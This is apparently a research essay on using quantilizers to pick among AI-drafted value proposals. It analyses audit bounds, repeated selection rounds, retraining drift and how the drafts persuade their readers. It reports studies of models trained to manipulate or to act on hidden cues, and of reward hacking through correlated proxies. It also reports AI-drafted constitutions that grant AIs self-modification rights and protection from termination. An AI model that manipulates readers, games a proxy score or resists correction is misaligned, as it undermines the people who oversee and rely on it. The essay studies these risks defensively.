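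Almost every constitution included protection against arbitrary termination and a few other provisions, but the model families otherwise emphasized different subjects. Half of the clauses from Z-AI's model concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% of those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. About 20% of the clauses from DeepSeek and Gemini concerned harm and forbidden acts, compared with about 8% of those from Mistral and Z-AI. Only 33 of the 627 clauses mentioned humans, and 27 of those came from Gemini and Mistral.

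The personas varied less than their descriptions suggested. In two of the six families, the Hegemon voted for every provision, and its opening proposals were already indistinguishable from those of the cooperative characters. Asking one model to write as a hundred people may therefore produce far fewer than a hundred points of view. Speaking order also influenced the text. The digital rights expert always spoke first because its file came first alphabetically, and it supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a speaker, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular debaters.

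Some provisions that might worry people were common. Of 49 clauses about an AI modifying itself, 41 made this a right, four restricted it, and none banned it. Such a right appeared in three quarters of the sessions and in every family. If it counted as a serious flaw, and the constitutions containing it scored highest, a quantilizer with q at 0.75 or below would always choose a constitution with that flaw. The models were asked for the rights of AI agents, so we can't use these shares to predict what they would write about an AI that serves people. The shares do show that a flaw can be typical of a drafter, in which case choosing randomly among its drafts offers no protection.

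The drafts omitted other questions altogether. Many clauses required an AI's consent before anyone rewrote it, but none addressed whether that consent would still bind the rewritten AI. A selection rule can't choose a draft that settles a question if the drafter never writes one.

Ricaud and Galushko suggest combining several models, so that one can make up for another's blind spots. This would help less if one model family's drafts were all manipulative. With equal shares from six families, those drafts would make up a sixth of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from only the top tenth, so it could still adopt a manipulative draft every time.

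### Does the rule add anything to a trusted generator?

If a developer has found a generator that can be trusted, adopting one of its drafts at random might seem simpler than quantilizing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that quantilizing loses as much safety as it gains in capability, and the mathematics partly supports this. Quantilizing makes every draft above the cut-off more likely by the same factor, so it can't change the odds between an excellent draft and a manipulative one if both are above it.

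The rule helps by discarding drafts that score badly. It helps most when the drafter often writes mediocre proposals but seldom manipulative ones, and when good proposals score higher than mediocre ones. It would help little if nearly every draft were already good.

A commenter on the post expects the purely statistical trade-off between safety and selection to matter little, and sees a greater danger that the generator learned from unsafe text. The experiments on approval training support this concern, since training can multiply the share of misleading texts several times before any selection rule applies. The commenter also suggests that a developer could avoid repeated sampling by training a second model on the selected outputs.

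Another way to get better drafts is to change the prompt, for instance by asking for a proposal that nearly everyone would support. This takes less work than drawing and scoring many drafts, but it puts no limit on how much more likely a bad draft can become. A new prompt could make a manipulative draft a thousand times more likely, and nobody would know without examining the new drafts.

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 10 bits at q = 0.001.

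- Suppose a fixed pseudo-random procedure lists drafts sampled from the base distribution. About one draft in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so one usually appears early in the list. An optimizer can identify it by its position, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant. It therefore does at least as well as the quantilizer.
- Suppose instead that the base distribution gives any text that takes n bits to describe a probability of about 2^(−n). The best such text then fills a top fraction of about that size, so a quantilizer with q that small does at least as well as an optimizer limited to n bits.

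The critics conclude that quantilizing amounts to restricting an AI's output, an approach that safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory. The reply is that what an AI can do with a few bits depends on the options it is choosing between. For example, people steering a robot by joystick might make coffee half the time, and a model might learn to imitate them. A 0.25-quantilizer of that model corresponds to an optimizer that uses two bits to pick one of four human-like attempts, so it will usually make coffee, and by ordinary means. If the base distribution were random motor commands, an optimizer with the same two bits could only make the robot twitch on the floor.

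With 3.3 bits, an optimizer can choose one of ten sampled value proposals. Even if it aims for the worst, choosing from ten samples can't make any draft more than ten times as likely as it was under the source. The equivalence is therefore no argument against quantilizing if the source is safe. But if the source often writes manipulative drafts, a few bits are enough to find one.

### What an audit can establish

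A developer can estimate how often a drafter writes bad proposals by having people read a random sample. If a share ε of its drafts are bad, the chance that none of n independent drafts is bad is (1 − ε)^n, which falls below 5% once ε exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if the readers find nothing wrong in n random drafts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Multiplying this bound by 1/q gives an upper limit on the chance of adopting a bad draft.

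| Clean drafts | Highest plausible share of bad drafts | Ceiling at q = 0.5 | Ceiling at q = 0.1 | Ceiling at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 95% | none |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

A 1% ceiling at q = 0.1 therefore requires 3,000 clean drafts. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. One bad draft among the 3,000 would raise the ceiling to about 1.6%.

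The developer can support the same figure with less reading by scoring 3,000 drafts with a reward model and having people read only the top 300. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose from those 300, so if all of them are clean, the chance of adopting a bad one is below about 1%, with the same confidence. The same audit of best-of-1,000 would need 300 separate winners, and therefore 300,000 drafts. However, an audit of only the top drafts is valid only for the score that ranked them, while an audit of random drafts remains valid if the developer later changes the score.

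Both methods assume that auditors can recognize bad drafts. If they catch only a share c of them, the limit on the rate rises from 3/n to 3/(cn). In the story task of Wen and colleagues, readers rejected only about 35% of wrong answers after the model was trained. At that rate, 3,000 apparently clean drafts would support a ceiling of 2.9% instead of 1%. Auditors with more than three minutes per text would probably do better. But if they never recognize a certain kind of manipulation, c is zero for that kind, and no number of apparently clean drafts can limit its rate. Such drafts are also likely to score well, since the people who supply approval scores would miss the manipulation too.

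A developer could estimate c by planting drafts with known flaws among the real ones. The estimate may be too optimistic, because deliberate flaws can differ from those a model acquires in training. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write them when given a hidden cue, but it did no better than chance on the misleading programs from Wen and colleagues' own experiment.

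Standard tests can also miss the problem. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety data to the training improved these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Other language models could detect open encouragement of harmful acts but sometimes missed subtler manipulation.

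The drafter is a poor choice of auditor. As Wei and colleagues' models learned to persuade, they became worse at recognizing their own fabrications, even though earlier versions of the same model could spot the later fabrications more easily than the earlier ones. They also made more mistakes when asked during a trial than when asked outside it. Extra training made them nearly perfect at detection but no more honest as prosecutors. This suggests that a separate model could learn to audit even if the drafter doesn't improve. However, the researchers could check every claim against a list of evidence, and no such list exists for a statement of values.

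### Drafts that are not independent

The 3/n calculation assumes that each draft is a separate piece of evidence. Thirty near-identical drafts provide little more information than one, so counting them as thirty overstates the strength of the audit. Suppose nobody had found a certain flaw in the 627 clauses that Ricaud and Galushko collected. If the clauses were independent, the flaw's rate would probably be below 0.5%. But clauses from one session come from the same debate. If the flaw affects whole sessions, 40 clean sessions show only that fewer than about 7% of sessions have it. If it affects whole model families, finding six clean families means the rate could still be as high as 39%, even if the six were a random sample of all families.

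Coordination between drafts has the same effect. A drafter that writes 30 proposals in one conversation can read the earlier ones, so whatever leads it to manipulate in one may affect the other 29. If each batch is either wholly manipulative or wholly clean, 3,000 clean drafts in 100 batches count as only 100 observations. The highest plausible rate of manipulation then rises from 0.1% to 3%, and the ceiling at q = 0.1 rises from 1% to 30%.

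The quantilizer's own ceiling holds even if the drafts aren't independent, and clustering can even reduce the final risk. If every pool that contains a manipulative draft contains only manipulative drafts, choosing within the pool can't make a manipulative draft more likely. But a developer who doesn't know how the drafts cluster can't count on this.

One precaution is to have the drafter write each draft in a new conversation with the same prompt, and to randomly assign the drafts to the auditors or the pool afterward. The drafter then can't write differently for the two groups. This doesn't protect against a drafter that manipulates only when it sees some cue, as the model in the therapy-like chats did with 2% of its users. If the cue is a type of reader or a topic that first comes up after the audit, even 3,000 clean drafts are no evidence of what the drafter will write then.

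## Does the bound survive repeated rounds and readers who are changed by the drafts?

The bound on harm applies to a single random choice from a fixed source, but developers may choose more than once. They may assemble a document clause by clause, send the chosen draft back for revision, or train the next drafter on the text they adopted. When MIRI announced quantilization, it warned that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This problem arises when harm comes from a combination of choices.

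### Choosing separately and choosing together

Taylor illustrates this with two games. In each, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount. The base distribution makes every number equally likely. If q is 0.125, the ceiling is 8.

Quantilizing each game separately means drawing both numbers at random from the range 0.875 to 1. Quantilizing the pair means drawing at random from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. This includes pairs like 0.6 and 0.95, which drawing separately would never produce.

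Now suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. A random pair meets this condition one time in 64. The joint rule picks such a pair one time in 8, so it multiplies expected harm by 8, as the guarantee allows. The separate rule picks such a pair every time, so it multiplies expected harm by 64.

The separate rule wins more on average, 1.875 against 1.667. But a joint rule with q = 1/64 has the same ceiling of 64 and wins slightly more than the separate rule, 1.882.

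### Clauses or whole documents

With m separate choices, the worst-case ceiling is (1/q)^m. Suppose a value proposal has 20 clauses, and a developer picks each one from the top tenth of the candidates for that clause. If the harm comes from the combination of clauses, the ceiling is 10^20. If the developer instead picks one whole document from the top tenth of candidate documents, the ceiling is 10.

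The table compares the two methods, assuming that clause scores vary independently and that a document's score is their sum.

| Rule | Worst-case ceiling | Average percentile of the chosen clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Each clause from its own top tenth | 10^20 | 95th |
| Each clause from its own top 89% | 10 | 55th |
| Whole document from the top tenth | 10 | 61st |

If the developer wants to keep the ceiling at 10, choosing whole documents gives a better result than picking clause by clause, although the latter yields much more popular clauses.

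A factor of 10^20 is possible only if the harm depends on all 20 clauses. A realistic loophole might depend on only two. One clause could tell the AI to accept correction from legitimate authorities, and another could let it judge legitimacy by its own principles. Readers might like each clause, but together they let the AI decide when to accept correction, which is the flaw in draft E. Suppose each wording makes up 1% of the candidates for its clause and scores in the top tenth. A random document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both wordings. The chance is 1 in 100 under the clause-by-clause rule and at most 1 in 1,000 under the whole-document rule.

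These figures assume that the drafter writes each clause independently. If it writes coherent documents, mixing clauses from different documents can produce a combination it would never have written, and then no ceiling applies. Showing the drafter the clauses chosen so far before it writes the next one would restore the ceiling, but only at 10^20.

Asking people about clauses is still useful because a clause takes much less time to judge than a document. A developer could have readers score clauses, add up the scores for each document as the drafter wrote it, and quantilize over the documents. The ceiling stays at 10 however the developer computes the scores.

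### When costs add up

Separate choices do no extra damage if the total cost is just the sum of each clause's own cost. Write E_P for an average under the clause-by-clause rule and E_B for an average under the base distribution. The single-choice bound holds for each clause, so adding up the clauses gives

Σ E_P[cost of clause i] ≤ (1/q) Σ E_B[cost of clause i].

For example, suppose that one candidate clause in 1,000 is harmful by itself and that such clauses always score highest. A random 20-clause document has a 2% chance of containing at least one. Picking each clause at random from the top tenth of candidates raises that chance to 18%. Picking a whole document at random from the top tenth of documents could raise it to almost 20%, so picking whole documents is no safer for this kind of flaw.

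Keeping one text in force for a long time also doesn't worsen the ratio. A bad document does more damage in ten years than in one, but so would a random draft. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) has a similar result for an agent that picks at random among the situations that seem to offer high reward, then stays in the one it picked. If the displayed reward is false in at most 0.1% of situations and high rewards are common enough, the agent's average loss per step is at most about 6% of the maximum reward, however long it runs.

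Taylor warns against assuming that the total cost of many actions is the sum of their separate costs. She imagines an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and eventually runs the record as a program. Each trade is a coin flip under the base distribution, so no single trade can become more than twice as likely. But a million trades could spell out the code of a dangerous AI. Quantilizing each trade independently would not produce that code, so the example shows only that a bound based on adding up costs would miss the danger.

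A set of values can cause harm through single clauses and through combinations of them. A vague clause about medical advice does harm by itself, whereas definitions, exceptions and priority rules take effect through other clauses. The most serious flaws, which weaken human control over the AI, can easily be spread over several clauses that each look reasonable. It therefore seems wiser to choose whole documents than individual clauses, even though the harmful combinations will usually involve only two or three clauses.

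### Rounds of critique and revision

Each revision round loosens the bound if the drafter sees the previous winner, as it does in the Habermas Machine. With a 0.1-quantilizer in each of r rounds, the bound is 10^r relative to a process that picks a random draft in every round, so four rounds give 10,000. The looser bound matters most when a flaw grows in steps, for instance when a draft gains a small exception in one round and a broader one in the next, and readers like both. If the drafter started afresh each time, only the final choice would count and the bound would stay at 10.

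One way to keep the ceiling at 10 is to select less strictly in each round, from the top 32% in each of two rounds or the top 56% in each of four. Another is to run 100 complete revision processes, choose at random within each, and quantilize only over the 100 final texts. Selection then happens only once, but people must write critiques for 100 separate processes.

Ratification can also act as a round of selection. If people reject some of the quantilizer's picks and the developer keeps drawing until people accept one, the ceiling becomes 1/(qa), where a is the share of picks they accept. At q = 0.1, the ceiling rises from 10 to 20 if people accept half of the picks.

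### When adopted drafts train the next drafter

The base distribution changes if adopted texts become examples or training data for the next drafter. Suppose again that one draft in 1,000 is an outlier that outscores all others, and that each new drafter perfectly imitates what a 0.1-quantilizer would choose from the previous one. Over three retrainings, the share of outliers rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 100%, even though every choice stays within the ceiling of 10 relative to the current drafter.

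A satisficing rule does better here. If 10% of the original drafts clear a fixed threshold, 1% of the passing drafts are outliers. The next drafter writes only drafts that pass, so the rule rejects nothing and the share of outliers stays at 1%. But if readers raised their aspiration level, and with it the threshold, as good drafts became common, as Simon would expect, that share would start to rise again.

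*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar loop. In each round, people see K outputs and choose one, with better-scoring outputs more likely to win, and the next model learns from the winners. One round can make an output at most K times more likely. Over many rounds, the model converges on the highest-scoring outputs that the original model could produce. But the drift stays bounded if each round's training data also includes enough material from a fixed reference source to keep the winners below 1/K of the total.

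The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer. Let f be the share of selected drafts in the training data, with the rest coming from the original drafter. If f is less than q, no draft ever becomes more than (1 − f)/(1 − f/q) times as likely as it was originally. The table shows this bound for the one-in-a-thousand outlier when q is 0.1.

| Selected drafts in the training data | Outliers the drafter eventually writes | Chance that the rule then adopts one |
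|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.19% | 1.9% |
| 9% | 0.91% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 20%, six retrainings are enough for the rule to adopt an outlier every time.

Ferbach and colleagues tested their loop on a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object. When they selected the pictures that an image classifier was most confident about, the proportions of the ten kinds became more and more unequal. When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the proportions stayed roughly even. A preference for clear, confident value proposals could likewise crowd out certain subjects without anyone intending it.

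Readers may change along with the drafter. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added simulated users whose tastes move toward whatever the model currently produces. With no reference data, any output with a large enough initial advantage comes to dominate. In their picture experiment, a slowly adapting user who initially preferred airplanes drove the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. A user who initially preferred cats drove the same model toward cats. When 90% of each round's data came from a fixed, balanced set, both runs ended close to an even mix.

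A half-and-half mix was weaker, leaving four of the less favored kinds at 6% to 8% of the output, against an even share of 10%. Wei, Xie and colleagues assumed the change in taste and did not measure it in people. If it does happen, approval scores would stay high throughout and give no warning.

For value proposals, the share of training text may understate the risk. A developer who uses constitutional AI trains the whole model on the adopted document, and that model may then draft the next version. As a safeguard, the developer could keep an archived copy of the original drafter for later rounds, but it would be an older and less capable writer. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* sees drift as an opportunity, because feeding outputs back would let a model improve gradually without anyone asking it to imitate a superhuman author. The reply is that a gradual path could also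 lead from an ordinary human author to a dangerous AI.

### What people read before the choice

The ceiling applies only to the draft people adopt, not to the drafts they read while choosing. If people score 1,000 drafts and one in 1,000 is manipulative, they read one manipulative draft on average, whichever rule picks the winner. These figures and the other exposure figures below come from the model, not from an experiment.

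The simplest way to reduce exposure is to use a smaller pool. A 0.1-quantilizer gets nearly all its benefit from 100 drafts, and cutting the pool from 1,000 to 100 reduces the expected number of manipulative drafts from 1 to 0.1. Dividing the drafts among readers also reduces exposure. If 500 people share 1,000 drafts and 20 people read each one, a manipulative draft reaches only 4% of the readers.

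Scorers swayed by the drafts can't make adoption exceed the bound, but they can carry their changed views into the ratifying vote or later rounds. Developers have at least three ways to limit this, each with a drawback.

A reward model could score the pool, so that people read only the draft that the rule picks. With the same outliers and a 0.1-quantilizer, that draft is manipulative 1% of the time. But people have to rate drafts to train the reward model. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to be useful. If this one needs as many, the raters could read up to 4,000 drafts, about four of them manipulative. The developer could reuse those ratings in later rounds, but the reward model would learn any errors the raters made.

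One panel could score the drafts and a second could ratify the chosen one without having read the others. This takes more people, and the ratifiers would know less about the alternatives. It also wouldn't make the chosen draft itself less persuasive, so the draft may sway the second panel just as it did the first.

A delay before ratification would let some of the persuasion fade. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author of two studies of chatbots and politics, as saying that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. The studies by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that most of it fades over five to ten months. During the delay, the old values stay in force, including any faults that the new draft would fix. People may also forget good arguments along with bad ones, and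 rereading the draft just before the vote could renew its effect.

A developer could use the delay to publish criticism. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could move belief substantially in either direction, and people trusted it more after it argued for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading arguments. Correcting a value proposal is harder, because someone must first notice what is misleading about it.

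### How much reading changes people

The best evidence on whether incidental exposure matters comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point (0.034 standard deviations), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (0.36 standard deviations).

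Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That doesn't apply to people who score value proposals, because their job is to read drafts written openly to persuade them. Their situation is closer to the one that produced 21 points. A fixed text would probably have a smaller effect than a conversation, but the study still gives more reason to worry about a well-argued draft than about a slight slant spread through many drafts.

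Hidden influence can be much stronger when people make a decision with an AI's help. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 specialists in causal inference analyzed data with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor, without the specialists' knowledge. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

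The difference may arise because people in the chatbot study already held a view on the policy, while the specialists faced choices that the evidence left open. Many questions about an AI's values are also open for most readers. An AI assistant that summarises or compares drafts for the scorers could therefore influence them more than any single draft does, which is a reason not to give the drafter that job.

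Warning people that an AI is trying to persuade them has had mixed results in other settings. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied AI conversations about conspiracy beliefs, such a warning did not detectably weaken the AI's effect. The estimated weakening was 1.8 points, with a range from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used 60 British policy positions, found that disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which cut its influence on economic misconceptions by 28%. A general warning on every value proposal might lower trust in honest and manipulative drafts alike, and so barely change the ranking.

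Removing the supporting arguments could do more to limit how much the drafts change their readers. In *Just the Facts*, the only condition that clearly differed from the standard one required the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade but let the AI present relevant facts, its effect was about as strong as in the standard condition. A developer could have readers score the bare clauses and see the arguments only later. If every draft is edited this way before scoring, the quantilizer's ceiling still holds relative to the edited drafts. But readers would score the drafts without the reasons that help them tell a thoughtful proposal from a list of familiar rules.

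## How much quality is given up, and how large should the fraction be?

A quantilizer often passes over the highest-scoring draft, which lowers quality when that draft is also the best choice. The size of the loss depends on how strongly approval scores correlate with true quality. Nobody has measured this correlation for value proposals, so the calculations below assume it is 0.6.

### The price when there are no outliers

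Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve, and that their correlation is 0.6. A draft whose score is one standard deviation above average is then, on average, 0.6 standard deviations above average in quality. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the expected quality under any rule that uses only scores is 0.6 times the average score of the drafts it adopts.

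Breeders who select by an imperfect measurement make the same calculation and call the average lead of the selected group its selection intensity. A table in the *Appendix* from Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch platform for agricultural knowledge, lists an intensity of 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.665 for the top 1%. Multiplying by 0.6 gives an expected quality of 1.05 for the top 10% of drafts and 1.60 for the top 1%.

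The expected quality of best-of-n depends on the average of the highest of n normal draws. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates this average as (0.2069 · ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. For 1,000 draws this gives 3.24, so best-of-1,000 has an expected quality of 1.94, compared with 0.92 for best-of-10.

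If there are no outliers, choosing at random from the top drafts only lowers quality. With 1,000 drafts, a developer who picks at random from the top 100 gains 1.05, compared with 1.94 for taking the top draft. Picking from the top ten keeps about four fifths of the 1.94. The loss is smaller when the score is a poor guide to quality, because every figure is proportional to the correlation between the two. Halving that correlation to 0.3 cuts the gap between the top draft and the top tenth from 0.89 to 0.45.

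Even the top-scoring draft is usually not the best one. Choosing by true quality would yield 3.24 from the same 1,000 drafts. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that when there are many candidates, the leader on one measure is rarely the leader on a correlated one, though it is still well above average.

### Adding rare outliers

The one-in-a-thousand outliers described earlier outscore all ordinary drafts, so best-of-1,000 adopts one 63% of the time. If these outliers have a quality of −10, ten standard deviations below average, the expected quality of the adopted draft is 0.37 × 1.94 − 0.63 × 10, or about −5.6. The table also shows results for outliers that are only mildly bad, with a quality of −1.

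| Rule | No outliers | Outliers of quality −1 | Outliers of quality −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draft | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Top half | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Top tenth | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Top hundredth | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-100 | 1.50 | 1.27 | 0.41 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1.94 | 0.08 | −5.6 |

The top tenth does best when the outliers are severe, and the top hundredth does best when they are mild. The two perform equally well when the outliers have a quality of about −4.6. Best-of-1,000 does badly in both cases. It would do worse than the top hundredth even if the outliers were of average quality, because it would so often adopt an average draft.

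Widening the pool raises its expected quality as long as the next draft down is expected to be better than the pool's current average. By this test, the best fraction is about 1.2% when outliers have a quality of −1, 4.6% at −10 and 27% at −100. A developer who has no idea how bad the worst drafts are therefore can't determine q to within a factor of 20.

Outliers can be much rarer than one in 1,000 and still justify random choice. If an outlier has a quality of −10, choosing at random from the top tenth beats taking the best of 1,000 drafts once outliers are more common than about one draft in 13,000. An audit that finds nothing wrong in 3,000 drafts can't rule out outliers at that rate.

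### Why choose at random if the errors are known?

In this example, a developer who knew that exactly 0.1% of drafts were outliers could do better without randomness. Adopting the draft at the 99.8th percentile would avoid every outlier and give an expected quality of 1.85, close to what best-of-1,000 achieves when there are no outliers. But if outliers actually made up 0.3% of drafts, the draft at that percentile would always be an outlier.

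The online discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* reaches a similar conclusion. If we know how quality and error are distributed, we can calculate the best percentile and should take it, but the answer can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions. One participant asks why a quantilizer doesn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles. In the example above, that would raise expected quality from 0.95 to 1.00, while the ceiling on the probability ratio would rise only from 10 to 11.1. The change helps if the outliers are in the top 1%, but if they score around the 95th percentile, it makes them slightly more likely to be adopted.

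A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, worked through the general case in *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*. Someone with correct beliefs about the errors in the scores can calculate each draft's expected quality from its score, and should adopt the draft with the highest expected quality. In one example, the errors are normally distributed but their spread varies from option to option, so expected quality peaks at a moderate score and falls back to average at extreme ones. In another, errors come from several sources, and expected quality rises and falls repeatedly as the score increases.

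In practice, the developer has only an estimate of that curve. Choosing the draft with the highest estimated quality favors drafts whose quality the estimate exaggerates, so the original problem also applies to the estimate. The team still expects the estimate to reduce the problem. The case for random choice therefore depends on ignorance about the errors, and it weakens as a developer learns more about them.

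### When only the correlation is known

A correlation of 0.6 guarantees much less than the first column of the table suggests. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst true quality that is consistent with a known correlation r. Their setting is reinforcement learning, but the result also covers a single choice. Let S be the average score of the drafts that a rule adopts, in standard deviations above the mean. The rule's expected quality, relative to a random draft, is at least

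r·S − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − S²).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the rule's choices depart from the base distribution. For a q-quantilizer, it equals 1/q − 1.

With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.6 and q at 0.1, this floor is −0.89, compared with +1.05 under the joint normal assumption. In the worst case, quality drops among exactly the drafts the rule selects from, while the correlation across all drafts stays at 0.6. A q-quantilizer is guaranteed to beat a random draft on average only if the correlation exceeds 0.603 for the top half, 0.81 for the top tenth and 0.96 for the top hundredth. No fraction qualifies at 0.6, because the top half has the lowest threshold.

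*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an earlier bound that is looser, at −1.08 for the top tenth, but implies the same minimum correlations. The paper also shows how a correlation can break down. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. A system that maximized average speed had its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. People hardly ever drive like that, so the behavior barely affected the original correlation. A correlation measured on typical value proposals could likewise miss a flaw that appears only in the most popular ones.

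### The fraction with the best guarantee

It is more useful to know k, the average harm that the score misses in a random draft. The quantilizer's bound implies that the expected true quality is at least the expected score minus k/q. Shrinking the fraction q raises the expected score but also raises k/q, so some value of q gives the best guarantee.

Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is

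1 − q/2 − k/q.

The guarantee's slope with respect to q is −1/2 + k/q², which is zero when q = √(2k). At that value of q, the guarantee is 1 − √(2k).

| Average hidden cost k | Best q | Guaranteed quality | Guarantee for a random draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.125 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

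An average hidden cost of 0.005 could mean that one draft in 200 looks perfect but is worthless, while the rest are as good as they look. That is enough to make the top tenth the best fraction to sample from.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives a similar square-root rule for choosing a threshold. If a share c of options may have false scores, the agent should pick at random among options scoring at least 1 − √c. If high scores are common enough, its guaranteed average is (1 − √c)². When c is 0.001, that is the loss of about 6% mentioned earlier. The formula for q limits the loss to 4.5% when k is 0.001, because it uses the average score of the adopted drafts instead of the lowest score that passes.

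Whether or not scores are spread evenly, the best cut-off is the score t at which the average excess over t equals k, counting drafts below t as zero. The guarantee then equals t, because admitting another draft improves the guarantee only if its score is higher than the guarantee so far. A developer can score a large sample of drafts, lower the cut-off from the top until the average excess reaches k, and use that cut-off as the threshold for a satisficing rule.

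In the five-draft example, the best cut-off is 5.58. Drafts B, C, D and E clear it, so q is 60%, and the guarantee is also 5.58. The 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee is only 1.5, although its actual expected quality is 6.5.

If k is above zero and scores have a maximum, the best guarantee never comes from the very top of the ranking, because k/q grows without limit as q shrinks. If the average score exceeds the lowest by less than k, a draft chosen at random from the whole set has the best guarantee, because narrowing the choice to higher-scoring drafts raises the average score by less than it raises k/q.

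### The option of adopting nothing

Even the best guarantee may be lower than the value of keeping existing values. If those values can stay in force, a cautious developer should then adopt nothing. With evenly spread scores and existing values of quality v, the best guarantee is higher than v only if the average hidden cost k is below (1 − v)²/2. That limit is 0.045 for existing values worth 0.7 and 0.005 for existing values worth 0.9, so the score must be much more trustworthy to justify replacing better values.

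For this comparison, v has to be the true quality of the present values, not their approval score, which may also be inflated. People have had time, though, to see how those values work in practice.

Strict use of this test favors the status quo. In the five-draft example, present values worth 6 would stay in force because the best guarantee is only 5.58, even though a 0.1-quantilizer would improve on them by half a point on average. The test suits a decision that would be hard to reverse. When people can easily withdraw a bad document, insisting on a guarantee may lose more value than it protects.

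### When k is uncertain

k can't be determined from approval scores alone, because it depends on true quality, which the scores only estimate. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* objects to choosing q from a tolerable level of harm, because we know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. It proposes instead measuring the score's accuracy on fresh examples from the base distribution and deriving q from an upper bound on the average error. When the bound is on the average gap between score and true quality, the rule with the best guarantee is always a quantilizer. For a different kind of bound, the best rule sometimes also excludes the top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy.

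For value proposals, the fresh examples would be random drafts that experts had examined in depth. Rare failures make such a sample misleading. If k is 0.005 because one draft in 200 is worthless, a sample of 100 drafts has a 61% chance of containing no worthless drafts, and the estimate of k would then be zero.

Bounds that allow for bad luck can be very loose. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error rate of a handwritten-digit recognizer whose estimated true rate was 1.8%. Overestimating k by the same factor of nine would make q three times too large, because q is proportional to the square root of k. If the true k were 0.005, the developer would use a q of 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the guarantee would fall from 0.90 to 0.83.

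If the developer underestimated k by a factor of nine, they would use a q of 0.033, and the guarantee would again be 0.83. A fourfold error in either direction lowers the guarantee only to 0.875, but a hundredfold error lowers it to about 0.50. A rough estimate of k is therefore good enough unless it could be off by a factor of 100.

Too large a q reliably produces a more mediocre document, while too small a q usually produces a better one but with a larger chance of a very bad one. For a choice that a community makes once and can't easily undo, erring toward a larger q seems safer.

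### The cost of producing drafts

A smaller fraction also requires more drafts. On average, a drafter writes 100 drafts to get one in the top 1%, compared with ten to get one in the top 10%. A 95% chance of getting at least one top-1% draft requires about 300.

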